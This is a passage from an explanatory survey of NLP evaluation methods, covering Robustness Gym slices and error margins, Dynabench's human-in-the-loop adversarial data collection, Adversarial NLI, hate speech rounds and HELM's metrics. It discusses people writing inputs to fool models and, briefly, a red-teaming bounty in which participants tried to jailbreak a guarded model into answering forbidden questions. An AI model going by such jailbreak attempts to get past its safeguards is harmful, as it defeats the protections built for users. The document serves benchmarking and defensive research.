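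That is an impressive number of tests for one afternoon, but the session is weaker evidence that the toolkit is easy to use. The team member rated it 5 out of 5 for ease of use after watching one of its creators operate it, and several of the researchers worked for Salesforce. The team also rated adversarial attacks 5 out of 5 for usefulness, although the account of the session doesn't list any.

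### Small slices and false alarms

A score on a slice is an estimate, and a small slice gives a rough one. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen examples right, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90% accuracy on 50 examples, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.083, or about 8 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The table applies the formula to some rows of the BERT report, which lists the number of examples but no margins.

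| Set | Examples | Accuracy | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SNLI examples | 9,840 | 90.9% | 0.6 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 109 | 90.8% | 5.4 |
| Negation in the premise | 39 | 79.5% | 12.7 |
| Synonyms swapped | 9,840 | 75.4% | 0.9 |
| Keyboard typos | 9,140 | 65.8% | 1.0 |

The drops for typos and synonyms are clearly not chance, but the drop for negated premises is less certain. If the model's true accuracy on them were 90.9%, it would still do this badly on 39 examples about 2% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of a real drop if the developer had tested only negated premises. But the report covers nine subpopulations, and the chance that at least one looks this bad through luck could be as high as 20%.

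The problem is much bigger with 172 subpopulations. If the Salesforce model were equally good on all of them and a developer ran a one-sided significance test on each at the 5% level, the developer should expect 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 false alarms. If the tests were also independent, there would be about a 15% chance of 12 or more. Goel and colleagues give no significance test, error margins or sizes for their 12 slices, so "significantly" may mean only that the drops looked large. Even the 18% drop is hard to judge without knowing the size of its slice. On 25 examples, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 72% or lower about 1% of the time, or once or twice in 172 slices of that size.

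A stricter threshold would remove most false alarms. Dividing 5% by 172 gives about 0.03% for each slice, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But it would also miss many real weaknesses in small groups. It is probably better to treat the worst slices as possible weaknesses and test them again on fresh examples, because a slice at the bottom of a long list is usually there partly through bad luck. Its score will tend to rise on the second test even if nobody has fixed anything.

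Transformations have an advantage here because the model is scored on the same examples before and after a change, so an unlucky choice of examples affects both scores.

### Common names and rare ones

The toolkit's most useful results come from named entity linking, the task of matching each name in a text to the right entry in a reference work such as Wikipedia. In a question about driving a Lincoln to Lincoln, the first "Lincoln" should match the car maker and the second the city in Nebraska. *Goodwill Hunting* (Goel, Orr and colleagues, 2021) compares services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with three research systems, including Bootleg and WAT. Amazon's service finds names but does not link them, so the researchers added a simple matching rule.

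The table shows the percentage of names in Wikipedia sentences that four of the systems linked correctly, grouped by how often the person, place or thing appears in Wikipedia.

| Entities | Examples | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Bootleg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 15,500 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 85.1 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 44.4 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Rare | 4,040 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 55.1 | 65.2 |
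| All | 49,500 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 66.8 | 78.7 |

Amazon and Google have almost the same average, but Google is 8 points better on common entities and 12 points worse on rare ones, so they aren't interchangeable for a developer. Google and Microsoft are level on common entities but more than 33 points apart on rare ones. The groups are large enough that chance can't explain these gaps. The gaps matter in practice because most of what users search for is rare.

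On a second benchmark, AIDA, a rule that always picked the most popular candidate beat every commercial service, with an F1 score of 56.4% against 54.7% for Microsoft, 52.5% for Amazon and 48.5% for Google. Goel and colleagues conclude that the services avoid the hard part of the task and return the best-known match. The lead over Microsoft is too small to prove this, and the rule had an advantage because it chose from candidates that Bootleg supplied. The pattern of errors is better evidence. On 99 sentences about NBA basketball, the three services scored between 7% and 9% and the popularity rule 14%, while Bootleg scored 69% and WAT 77%. Presumably "Chicago" in a basketball report usually means the team, while the best-known match is the city. Some of the other sports slices are too small to support firm conclusions. Microsoft's 91.6% on skating, which Goel and colleagues call a strength,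 comes from 42 sentences.

Google and Microsoft scored much lower on sentences where no name had a capital than on sentences where every name did. Google's score fell from 54.1% to 38.2% and Microsoft's from 66.0% to 35.7%, while Amazon's fell only from 54.6% to 49.6%. The original Robustness Gym paper first describes Amazon as sensitive to capitals and then as stable, and the figures support the second description. The two groups contain different sentences, so the ones without capitals might have been harder. That seems unlikely, because WAT did slightly better on them and the popularity rule did equally well. Removing the capitals from the same sentences would have shown whether their absence caused the drops, which is a good reason to have transformations and subpopulations in one tool.

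Goel and colleagues then tried to repair a weakness they had found in Bootleg, which often linked a name such as "Germany" to the country when the sentence was about its football team. They took a small version of Bootleg, relabelled training examples with strong sporting cues such as "match against", and trained it further. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the team names that the model had mistaken for countries. But that slice contained only the model's own errors, so its accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Across the whole test, teams mistaken for countries fell from 216 to 161, while countries mistaken for teams rose from 201 to 254. A developer who checked only the repaired slice would have missed these new errors, though some of them may be correct answers, since Wikipedia's labels are sometimes wrong.

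### Different summarisers, same weak spots

Goel and colleagues also compared seven programs that summarise news articles, scoring each by how many words its summary shared with a reference summary. The simplest program, Lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the article, while T5, a neural network, writes its own. Both scored 9 points below their own averages on the articles whose reference summaries used the most new wording. All seven programs did worst where the reference summary left out the most material, and they generally scored well or poorly on the same slices. Goel and colleagues found this surprising because the programs work so differently.

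The scoring probably explains part of it. They measure new wording, or abstractiveness, as

abstractiveness = 1 − (share of the reference summary's words and phrases that also occur in the article)

When few of the reference summary's words appear in the article, no choice of copied sentences can match many of them, so Lead-3's low score on this slice is nearly inevitable. T5 can use other words, but it gets no credit for a good paraphrase that differs from the reference. Goel and colleagues suspect that the measure misses real differences between the programs.

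### What became of the toolkit

Robustness Gym's ideas have lasted better than its software. Goel and colleagues rebuilt it to work with Meerkat, a table-like data structure, and extended it from text to images, video and time series. Eyuboglu, Desai and Goel developed Meerkat for exploring datasets interactively as well as for testing models. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked Meerkat in March 2025, its code had last changed in December 2024.

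Robustness Gym took its transformations from existing libraries. Like other automatic tests, it can raise false alarms, for instance when an approximate synonym changes the right answer. For *TextFlint*, a rival toolkit, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) had people rate each transformation for grammar and plausibility. They also argued that general changes such as typos often miss the main weaknesses of a particular task, so they wrote 60 task-specific transformations alongside 20 general ones. In more than 67,000 evaluations of 95 models and systems, almost all the models performed markedly worse on the altered inputs, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on some tasks, including NLI. Gui and colleagues concluded that most of the models were almost unusable in real conditions, but this goes too far because the tests do not measure how often real users write in these ways.

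Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *NL-Augmenter*, offered co-authorship to other researchers who contributed transformations. They collected 117 transformations and 23 filters for selecting subpopulations, and HELM later drew on the collection. The transformations range from British and American spelling to Yoda's word order, a much wider variety than a single team would be likely to produce. One replaces letters with others that look similar, which people can usually still read. It cut a RoBERTa model's accuracy on film reviews from 94% to 56%, and a larger RoBERTa model's accuracy on NLI from 91% to 47%.

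Dhole and colleagues also compared types of transformation on four models. Surprisingly, changes that contributors or organisers had tagged as always preserving meaning lowered scores by 7% to 11% on average, depending on the model, while changes tagged as possibly altering meaning lowered them by only 1.5% to 5.5%, even though they affected more of the sentences. The models may depend more on the surface form of words than on meaning. But Dhole and colleagues admit that people assigned many of the tags by hand, perhaps inconsistently. Some of the averages also rest on very few cases, such as the 31% drop reported for character-level changes in NLI, which comes from a single transformation.

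Researchers now break down the scores of large language models in much the same way, usually by subject or skill. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B does well in most areas of machine learning but ranks last among the open models on online and sequential learning. It also finds that models often rank differently on a single competency than they do on average. When a competency has few questions, some of these differences would appear by chance, so small slices are still a problem.

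The answer format can also change how models rank. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on most skills when the questions are multiple choice, but GPT-4o leads on six of seven when models answer in the question's natural form. In either format, a model's scores can vary widely between skills. With natural-form answers, GPT-5.4 scores 0.826 on one skill and 0.500 on another.

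*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and Akhtar, 2026) uses a language model to identify the skills that each question requires, so the groups don't have to be chosen by hand. It then applies cognitive diagnosis models, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing that infers separate abilities from a person's answers. The resulting profiles predict a model's answers to new questions more accurately than its average score does. The method may also work better with small groups, because one question can count as evidence about several skills.

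## Dynabench: people writing examples to defeat the current model

With CheckList or Robustness Gym, a developer has to guess where a model might be weak before testing it. Dynabench lets people find weaknesses by trial and error. They write an example on a website, see a live model's answer almost at once, and try again if the model was right. Researchers call this data collection with a model in the loop. Facebook's AI laboratory opened the site on 24 September 2020, the date of its launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020). MLCommons, the engineering consortium that later took over the platform, gives the year as 2018, which seems to be a mistake.

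Part of the case for Dynabench is that fixed benchmarks saturate, meaning that most models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. By Meta AI's count, researchers took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, about six to beat them on the image benchmark ImageNet, and about one on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Kiela and colleagues recall that GLUE's creators had thought it beyond the methods of the day, and that models soon led the leaderboard of its harder successor too. Yet the same models still failed simple examples written to test them. When a benchmark saturates, Dynabench collects new examples against the latest models. Meta AI wrote that this process "cannot saturate", which is true only in the sense that someone can always start another round, since the dataset from any one round is as fixed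 as GLUE.

Kiela and colleagues also argue that the average case is much less interesting than the worst case if people are going to rely on a system in critical settings. This argument applies strongly to a hate speech filter, because some users will keep rewording a post until it gets through. It applies less to a program that answers questions about Wikipedia, because few people have any reason to trick the program. The value of the method then depends on whether ordinary users run into the same failures by accident.

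### One round of Adversarial NLI

Dynabench was modelled on an earlier dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues built in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). They hired writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and collected examples in rounds.

1. The writer receives a passage and a target label. Here the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the label was "contradiction".
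2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The model answers, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. In this case it wrongly chose "entailment". If it had been right, the writer would have tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. The writer explains why the model may have failed, and two other people check the label. One agreed that this was a contradiction and the other chose "neutral", so a third person broke the tie in the writer's favour.
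5. The researchers train a new model on the old and new data together, and the next round begins with that model as the target.

The test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training set also includes the attempts that the model got right, which nobody checked.

| Round | Target model | Source of passages | Examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
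| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 and a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to guides | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In the last two rounds, the software picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit a single model's quirks. The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages alone, confirmed errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1% and then to 6.9%.

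Other people checked the examples where the model disagreed with the writer's label. They confirmed the label in 62% of these cases in round 1, but in only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Without this check, many of these examples would have been wrongly counted as model errors.

Even some confirmed errors are debatable. In one passage, Greg gives all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official answer is "contradiction", but in logic "all" implies "some", so the model's answer of "entailment" is easy to defend. Another hypothesis gives the ages of two films as 41 and 15, which was correct only in 2019. Such cases seem uncommon, since an expert who examined 500 examples from each round flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or doubtful.

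After all three rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on all the data scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing would score 33%. The scores are low partly because a test set built from one model's errors will be hard for that model and similar ones. The original BERT model scored 0% on the first test set for this reason. XLNet, a different model trained on the same data, beat RoBERTa by 2 points on the second test set and 4 on the third, although RoBERTa did better on SNLI and MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues therefore used two different kinds of model as targets in a fourth round.

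The method did not remove shortcuts either. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses, like the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had used on SNLI, scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two test sets, within 3 points of the model that also read the passages. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the tests. They rule out poor training data because a model trained on Adversarial NLI alone did well on MultiNLI. But 46.3% is 13 points better than guessing, so the writers must still have left clues in their wording.

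The writers' tactics depended on the passages as well as the model. Numbers and dates featured in 38% of the sampled errors in round 1 but in less than half that share by round 3, when fewer of the passages were Wikipedia articles that open with dates. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled all three development sets by hand to find which types of inference were hardest for each model.

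### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate, or vMER:

vMER = model errors confirmed by other people / all examples collected

Kiela and colleagues reported it for the platform's first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
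| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" concludes that NLP is far from solved, but warns that the rates are not necessarily comparable, because the tasks used different models and interfaces. The table therefore doesn't show that hate speech is harder for models than question answering.

What counts as an error depends on the task. An NLI model fails if it picks the wrong one of three labels. Question answering has no list of labels, so Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, compared the words in the model's answer with those in the writer's. They counted the model as right if the overlap score was above 40%, so that "New York City" would pass when the writer had chosen "New York". A stricter threshold would have raised the same model's error rate.

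The skill of the writers matters at least as much. If failed attempts count as examples, a model's error rate is 20% when a writer needs five attempts to fool it and 50% when a writer needs two. Skill depends on selection, training and pay. Nie and colleagues raised their payments as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for each confirmed error. Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 for a set of up to five questions and personally reviewed each worker's trial questions before admitting them. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a paper on hate speech, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues employed trained annotators at £16 an hour.

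The interface also affects how much feedback writers get. A writer who sees the model's probabilities can tell whether an attempt came close, but the hate speech annotators wrote about half of their later examples without seeing the model's answers.

Comparing how often people fool different models makes more sense within a single project. Bartolo and colleagues kept the passages, pay and rules the same for three models. Their workers fooled BiDAF, the oldest, 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The models that were fooled less often also scored higher on SQuAD.

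The published rates also don't match those in the projects' own papers. Nie and colleagues report a confirmed error rate of 9.52% on 169,265 examples, while the table gives 33.24%. The table includes only 1,029 more examples, and even if all of them were confirmed errors, the rate would rise only to about 10%. For hate speech, Vidgen and colleagues report 36.6% on the same number of examples as the table, which gives 43.90%.

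The sentiment figures also differ, probably because of how mixed-sentiment sentences were counted. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers fooled the model about 19% of the time, but this figure does not count sentences that the checkers judged to have mixed sentiment. These made up about 17% of the total, and the model could never answer "mixed". Counting them as errors gives roughly 36%, close to the 35.00% in the table. Kiela and colleagues do not explain any of the differences. People could still fool these models, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

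### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate speech project offers the best evidence that the loop improves models, because it included an outside test. Vidgen and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Over four months, twenty annotators tried to fool this model and its successors. From the second round on, half the entries were contrast sets, in which an annotator changes a text just enough to reverse the correct label. For example, an attack on a religious group is no longer hate speech if the annotator changes the target to the local council.

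The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were also getting better, so the model may have improved somewhat even while the rate was flat at the end. It can't have improved much, since the final model scored only about one point higher than its predecessor on the last round's test set. Threats were the easiest kind of hate to detect, and praise for hateful groups or acts was the hardest, fooling the models more than half the time.

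Kiela and colleagues report that accuracy on HateCheck, a set of behavioural tests by Röttger and colleagues, rose from 60% for the first model to 94% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues give 95% for the last model in a later version of their paper. Perspective, the best system Röttger and colleagues tested, had scored 77%. The last model did about equally well on hateful cases (95%) and harmless ones (93%). The second model had scored 91% on hateful cases but 67% on harmless ones, so it flagged a third of the harmless cases as hateful.

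The result is impressive, but HateCheck was not a fully independent test. In the second round, annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses from earlier research, and HateCheck covers many of the same ones. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and found 21 sentences that match between the two datasets, apart from capitals and punctuation. That overlap is tiny, but the shared kinds of behaviour may matter more. Luz de Araujo and Roth later showed how much a model's score on such tests can rise when its training data cover the same behaviours.

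Annotators quickly fell into habits. In the second round, some reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group's name, so Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. Models also did substantially worse on text by annotators whose work was not in the training data, so about half of each test set came from such annotators.

Agreement between annotators also fell, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) dropping from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. The later rounds contained more subtle hostility, which people often disagree about, so some of the models' errors in those rounds are probably matters of opinion.

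### Starting from a real sentence

Potts and colleagues looked for a way to keep writers from repeating themselves. In small pilots, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real Yelp review. The edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and were more like ordinary reviews. Most workers who were given a sentence made real changes to it, and hardly anyone submitted it unchanged or ignored it completely.

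Dozens of the sentences that workers wrote from scratch used the same trick of reporting someone else's opinion and then contradicting it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model trained on many such sentences could learn the pattern as a new shortcut, so Potts and colleagues used only edited sentences in their test set. The pilots were too informal to measure the benefit precisely, but giving people a real sentence to edit takes almost no extra effort and seems well worth doing.

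The finished test set has 720 sentences, on which the target model scores 33.3% and people about 90%. The difference does not measure how far the model falls short of people. Potts and colleagues chose sentences so that the model would do no better than chance, which lowers its score, and kept only those on which at least four of five checkers agreed, which raises the human score.

### Cost and free-text answers

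Kiela and colleagues concede that the method is expensive. Writing and checking an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They argue that harder examples may be worth more and that the resulting benchmarks may last longer. To justify its higher cost by lasting longer, an Adversarial NLI example would have to stay useful twice as long as one from SNLI. That is plausible for a dataset designed to outlast its predecessors, but they acknowledge that it was uncertain.

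Errors also tend to take longer to collect, and so cost more, as models improve. In Adversarial NLI, each confirmed error took an average of about three minutes in the first round and nearly six in the second. Costs also vary with the task. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each, including worker training.

The method is harder to apply to text generation. In classification, the writer knows the correct label in advance, so a program can immediately check whether the model was wrong. A summary or a chatbot's reply has no single correct form. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions with tempting wrong options, or asking the annotator whether the output is good enough. The second solution is simpler and works for almost any task, but the annotator who judges the output also earns a bonus when the model fails. This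 makes checks by other people even more important than they are for labels.

### From four tasks to a hosting service

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Dynatask, which Facebook AI (2021) announced a year after the platform's launch, reduced this to writing a short configuration file. The file specifies the model's input and output and how to score the output (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022, *Dynatask*). The software then builds web pages for writing and checking examples, and a leaderboard that can rank models on accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness.

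By then the platform had 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples. The newer tasks included answering questions about images and detecting hate expressed with emoji. Facebook had promised to fund the annotators for the first four tasks, but Thrush and colleagues required the owners of new tasks to find and pay their own.

This made Dynabench much easier to use for hosting competitions than for collecting adversarial examples, and several groups used it that way. The organisers of a machine translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used its leaderboard and scoring but collected no data there. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a contest to train language models on small amounts of text also took its entries through Dynabench. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes the same arrangement for the 2023 challenges of DataPerf, a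 project that compares datasets and ways of selecting data.

MLCommons formed a working group to develop Dynabench, and the original code repository now directs contributors there. MLCommons later merged this group with the one for DataPerf. According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page, in July 2025 the combined group still considered dynamic adversarial collection a central aim and planned three new tasks a year, including a major one such as safety, but it was still looking for sustainable funding.

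Finding workers has also become harder. Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September 2026. Nie et al., Bartolo et al. and Potts et al. all relied on it, and Dynabench's software could connect to it, so anyone who wants to repeat their rounds needs to find workers elsewhere.

### The same method on current models

The method is now common outside Dynabench. In human red teaming, people try to make a model produce harmful output, adjusting each attempt to its last response. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a single technique that made a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded, although that version of the system also refused too many harmless requests. The result is useful,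 but as with vMER, it depends on who takes part, how long they try and what they can earn, so another group might have succeeded.

Benchmark builders also use current models to filter questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each submission on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Experts then reviewed the rest. The low initial scores were therefore partly a result of this selection, as they were for Adversarial NLI and DynaSent.

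Filtering of this kind raises the share of faulty questions, and the effect grows as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 95 correctly. The filter keeps the 9 or 10 sound questions that the model misses and all 5 faulty ones, assuming that the model does not give the same wrong answers. About a third of the remaining questions are then faulty, up from 5% before filtering. If the model answered 98% of the sound questions correctly, more than 70% of the remaining questions would be faulty.

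Faulty questions are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reviewers can remove many of them, but a question that defeats the best models may also be hard to check, so validation takes more time and expertise as models improve.

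## HELM: many scenarios and several metrics for every model

CheckList, Robustness Gym and Dynabench mostly tested models that each did one task. By 2022 a single large language model could answer questions, summarise news and classify reviews without further training, when given a prompt describing the task. Developers chose their own tests for these models, and Liang and colleagues found that the choices barely overlapped. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, even counting other researchers' results from different conditions. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Results on a shared dataset weren't always comparable either. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, some teams had fine-tuned their models and others had only prompted them.

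Liang and colleagues argued that benchmark builders should first list everything they want to measure, then measure what they can and report the rest as missing. Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of existing datasets, which made their gaps hard to see. Liang and colleagues also wanted to test every model under the same conditions and measure several properties on the same task. If a benchmark tests accuracy on news summaries and toxicity on unrelated prompts, nobody can tell whether the most accurate summariser also writes the most toxic summaries.

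### From use cases to datasets

A scenario in HELM is a use case defined by a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers the kind of text, the people who wrote it or appear in it, and the period it comes from. One possible scenario is answering questions in English about notes that doctors write today. Another is detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt.

To choose tasks, Liang and colleagues started from the subject areas of a leading NLP conference and kept the six tasks that ordinary users encounter directly. They excluded NLI, the source of much of the earlier evidence on shortcuts, because few people use it as an application.

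| Task | Core scenarios | Examples of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | Google searches, stories, school and professional exams |
| Information retrieval | 2 | Web passages to rank by how well they answer a query |
| Summarisation | 2 | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis | 1 | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection | 1 | Comments on news sites |
| Other text classification | 1 | Eleven practical jobs, such as sorting bank customers' queries |

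HELM's scenarios cover a range of tasks and domains, but not every combination of the two. All the sentiment examples are film reviews, so HELM doesn't measure how well a model identifies sentiment in airline complaints. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that important combinations may be missing.

HELM also includes 26 targeted scenarios, each testing a particular skill or risk. These cover knowledge of language and facts, reasoning, copying of copyrighted text, disinformation, bias and toxic output. Of HELM's 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream evaluation of language models.

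BBQ shows why the targeted tests are useful. Its questions are about people from different social groups, and the text doesn't give enough information to answer some of the questions. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose errors on those questions followed common social stereotypes, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen one of them.

### Seven kinds of measurement

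Liang and colleagues chose the metrics in a similar way. They listed the properties that AI conferences ask researchers to study, then kept those that a tester can measure without knowing a model's internals or how its developers built it. This excluded interpretability and privacy and left seven categories.

| Category | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of correct answers, or the similarity to a reference answer |
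| Calibration | Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Robustness | Accuracy that survives changes to the input |
| Fairness | Accuracy across dialects and social groups |
| Bias | How unevenly a model's own text mentions different groups |
| Toxicity | The share of a model's own text that an automatic classifier rates as toxic |
| Efficiency | Mainly the time a model takes to respond |

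HELM's 16 core scenarios and seven metric categories give 112 combinations, and Liang and colleagues measured 98 of them, or 87.5%. Eight of the missing combinations are for bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice datasets, where the models write no text. The other six are for calibration, robustness and fairness in summarisation. Liang and colleagues doubted they could measure robustness and fairness properly there, because it is hard to specify how a good summary should change when the article does.

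Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 comments a 70% probability of being toxic, about 700 of them should be toxic. If only 600 are, the error is 10 percentage points. HELM sorts a model's answers into ten equal-sized groups by confidence, calculates this gap for each group, and averages the gaps. Good calibration matters most when a system passes its doubtful cases to a person, because the model's confidence determines which cases are passed on.

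HELM measures fairness in two ways. The first, counterfactual fairness, changes an example and checks whether the model still answers correctly. It can, for instance, replace "grandfather" with "grandmother", or swap words of standard American English for African American English equivalents. The second compares performance on unaltered text by or about different groups. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, needed 1.506 bits per byte to predict tweets labeled White-aligned English and 2.114 for those labeled African American English (lower is better).

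Comparing real tweets gives better evidence about dialect than swapping single words, which Liang and colleagues admit is a poor imitation of African American English. They expect swapping to exaggerate differences between groups, but it could also hide some because it leaves the grammar unchanged.

The measures of bias and toxicity are also rough. Toxicity scores come from Perspective, the classifier that Röttger and colleagues found to misjudge most negated hate and most counter speech. The measure of racial bias counts surnames common among White, Hispanic and Asian people, but has no list for Black people. On one dataset of stories, all but three models scored 0.667, the worst possible value. A model gets that score whenever all the listed surnames in its output belong to one group, which can easily happen when there are few of them.

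### The robustness score

HELM alters each example, scores the model on every version, and keeps only the lowest score. It then averages these lowest scores over all *n* examples:

Robustness = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here *x* is an example, *T* is a rule that alters it, *y* is the correct answer, and *m* scores the model's answer. The original example always counts as one of the versions, so a model's robustness can never be higher than its accuracy. This is called worst-case robustness, though it covers only the versions tried.

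The number of versions therefore affects the score. Suppose a model answers each version correctly 90% of the time. With four versions and independent errors, it gets all four right on about 66% of the examples (0.9⁴). If it failed on the same examples in every version, it would still score 90%.

| Versions, including the original | Score if errors are independent | Score if the model always fails on the same examples |
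|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Real models will usually fall between the last two columns. A model that scores 66% for robustness on one benchmark may therefore be better than a model that scores 75% on another benchmark that tries fewer versions. Comparisons within HELM are fair because every model gets the same treatment.

In the core runs, Liang and colleagues applied several changes together, which apparently leaves two versions of each example. The software lowercases the text, shortens phrases such as "it is" to "it's", tries to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, and adds extra spaces. "It is in the garden" could become "it's in teh garden". Combining the changes takes much less computing, but when a score drops, a developer can't tell whether the typos or the missing capitals caused it. Robustness Gym's reports are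 more useful for repairing a model because they have a separate row for each change.

The score is also stricter than an invariance test in CheckList, because a model can pass that test by giving the same wrong answer twice, while HELM requires the right answer both times.

Testing equivariance requires examples where an edit changes the correct answer, and programs can't easily make these for arbitrary text. Liang and colleagues relied on contrast sets, in which experts had made small edits to existing examples. These were available for only two of the core datasets, the film reviews in IMDB and the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. They count 14 of HELM's 16 robustness cells as filled, but only two of those include equivariance.

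The results on those two datasets suggest that the gap matters. GPT-J, a small open model, was 55% accurate on BoolQ, but it answered both the original and the edited questions correctly only 3.6% of the time. A model that always answered "yes" would get about half of a balanced set right and score zero on this test, and GPT-J's results were close to that. Every model's score on BoolQ fell significantly. On IMDB, where typos had little effect on most models, one of the most accurate models lost more than 8% on the contrast set.

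### Thirty models under one set of conditions

Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Some were open models that anyone could download, some were available only through paid services, and three were closed models that the developers gave the researchers special access to. The 4,939 runs cost $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. The developers of the closed models covered the cost of running them.

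HELM raised coverage of its core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. The remaining gaps came from technical problems, such as models that didn't return the probabilities some scenarios require. The increase is probably the project's clearest achievement, because it let researchers compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test.

The most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models across the core scenarios. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second. Anthropic's model came third, though it was a tenth of TNLG's size. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to follow instructions, which Liang and colleagues think was an efficient way to raise accuracy. Liang and colleagues reported win rates for each metric but chose not to combine the metrics into one overall score.

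Some of the differences between models are tiny. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate on all nine question-answering scenarios, but its lead on HellaSwag was 81.5% to 81.1%. HELM uses at most 1,000 test examples per scenario, so this lead amounts to about four questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their findings may not be statistically significant.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated. On question answering, changes to the input typically lowered a model's score by 5 to 10 points, and the most accurate models usually remained near the top. The way HELM calculates robustness partly explains the correlation, because it always includes the original example, and a model that gets that example wrong gets no credit for any other version. Liang and colleagues agree that the finding depends in part on their choice of measure. Large exceptions are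 also possible despite the strong correlation, which matters when deciding whether accurate models need separate robustness tests.

The most striking exception was TNLG on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about books and film scripts. It had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, but its robustness was only 38.9%. The need to be right on both the original and the altered text can't alone explain so large a fall. If TNLG had been as accurate on the altered text as on the original, it would still have scored about 53% (0.726 × 0.726) even if its errors on the two were independent, so it must have handled the altered text much worse. This result contradicts Liang and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that none of the most accurate models suffered an especially large drop in question answering.

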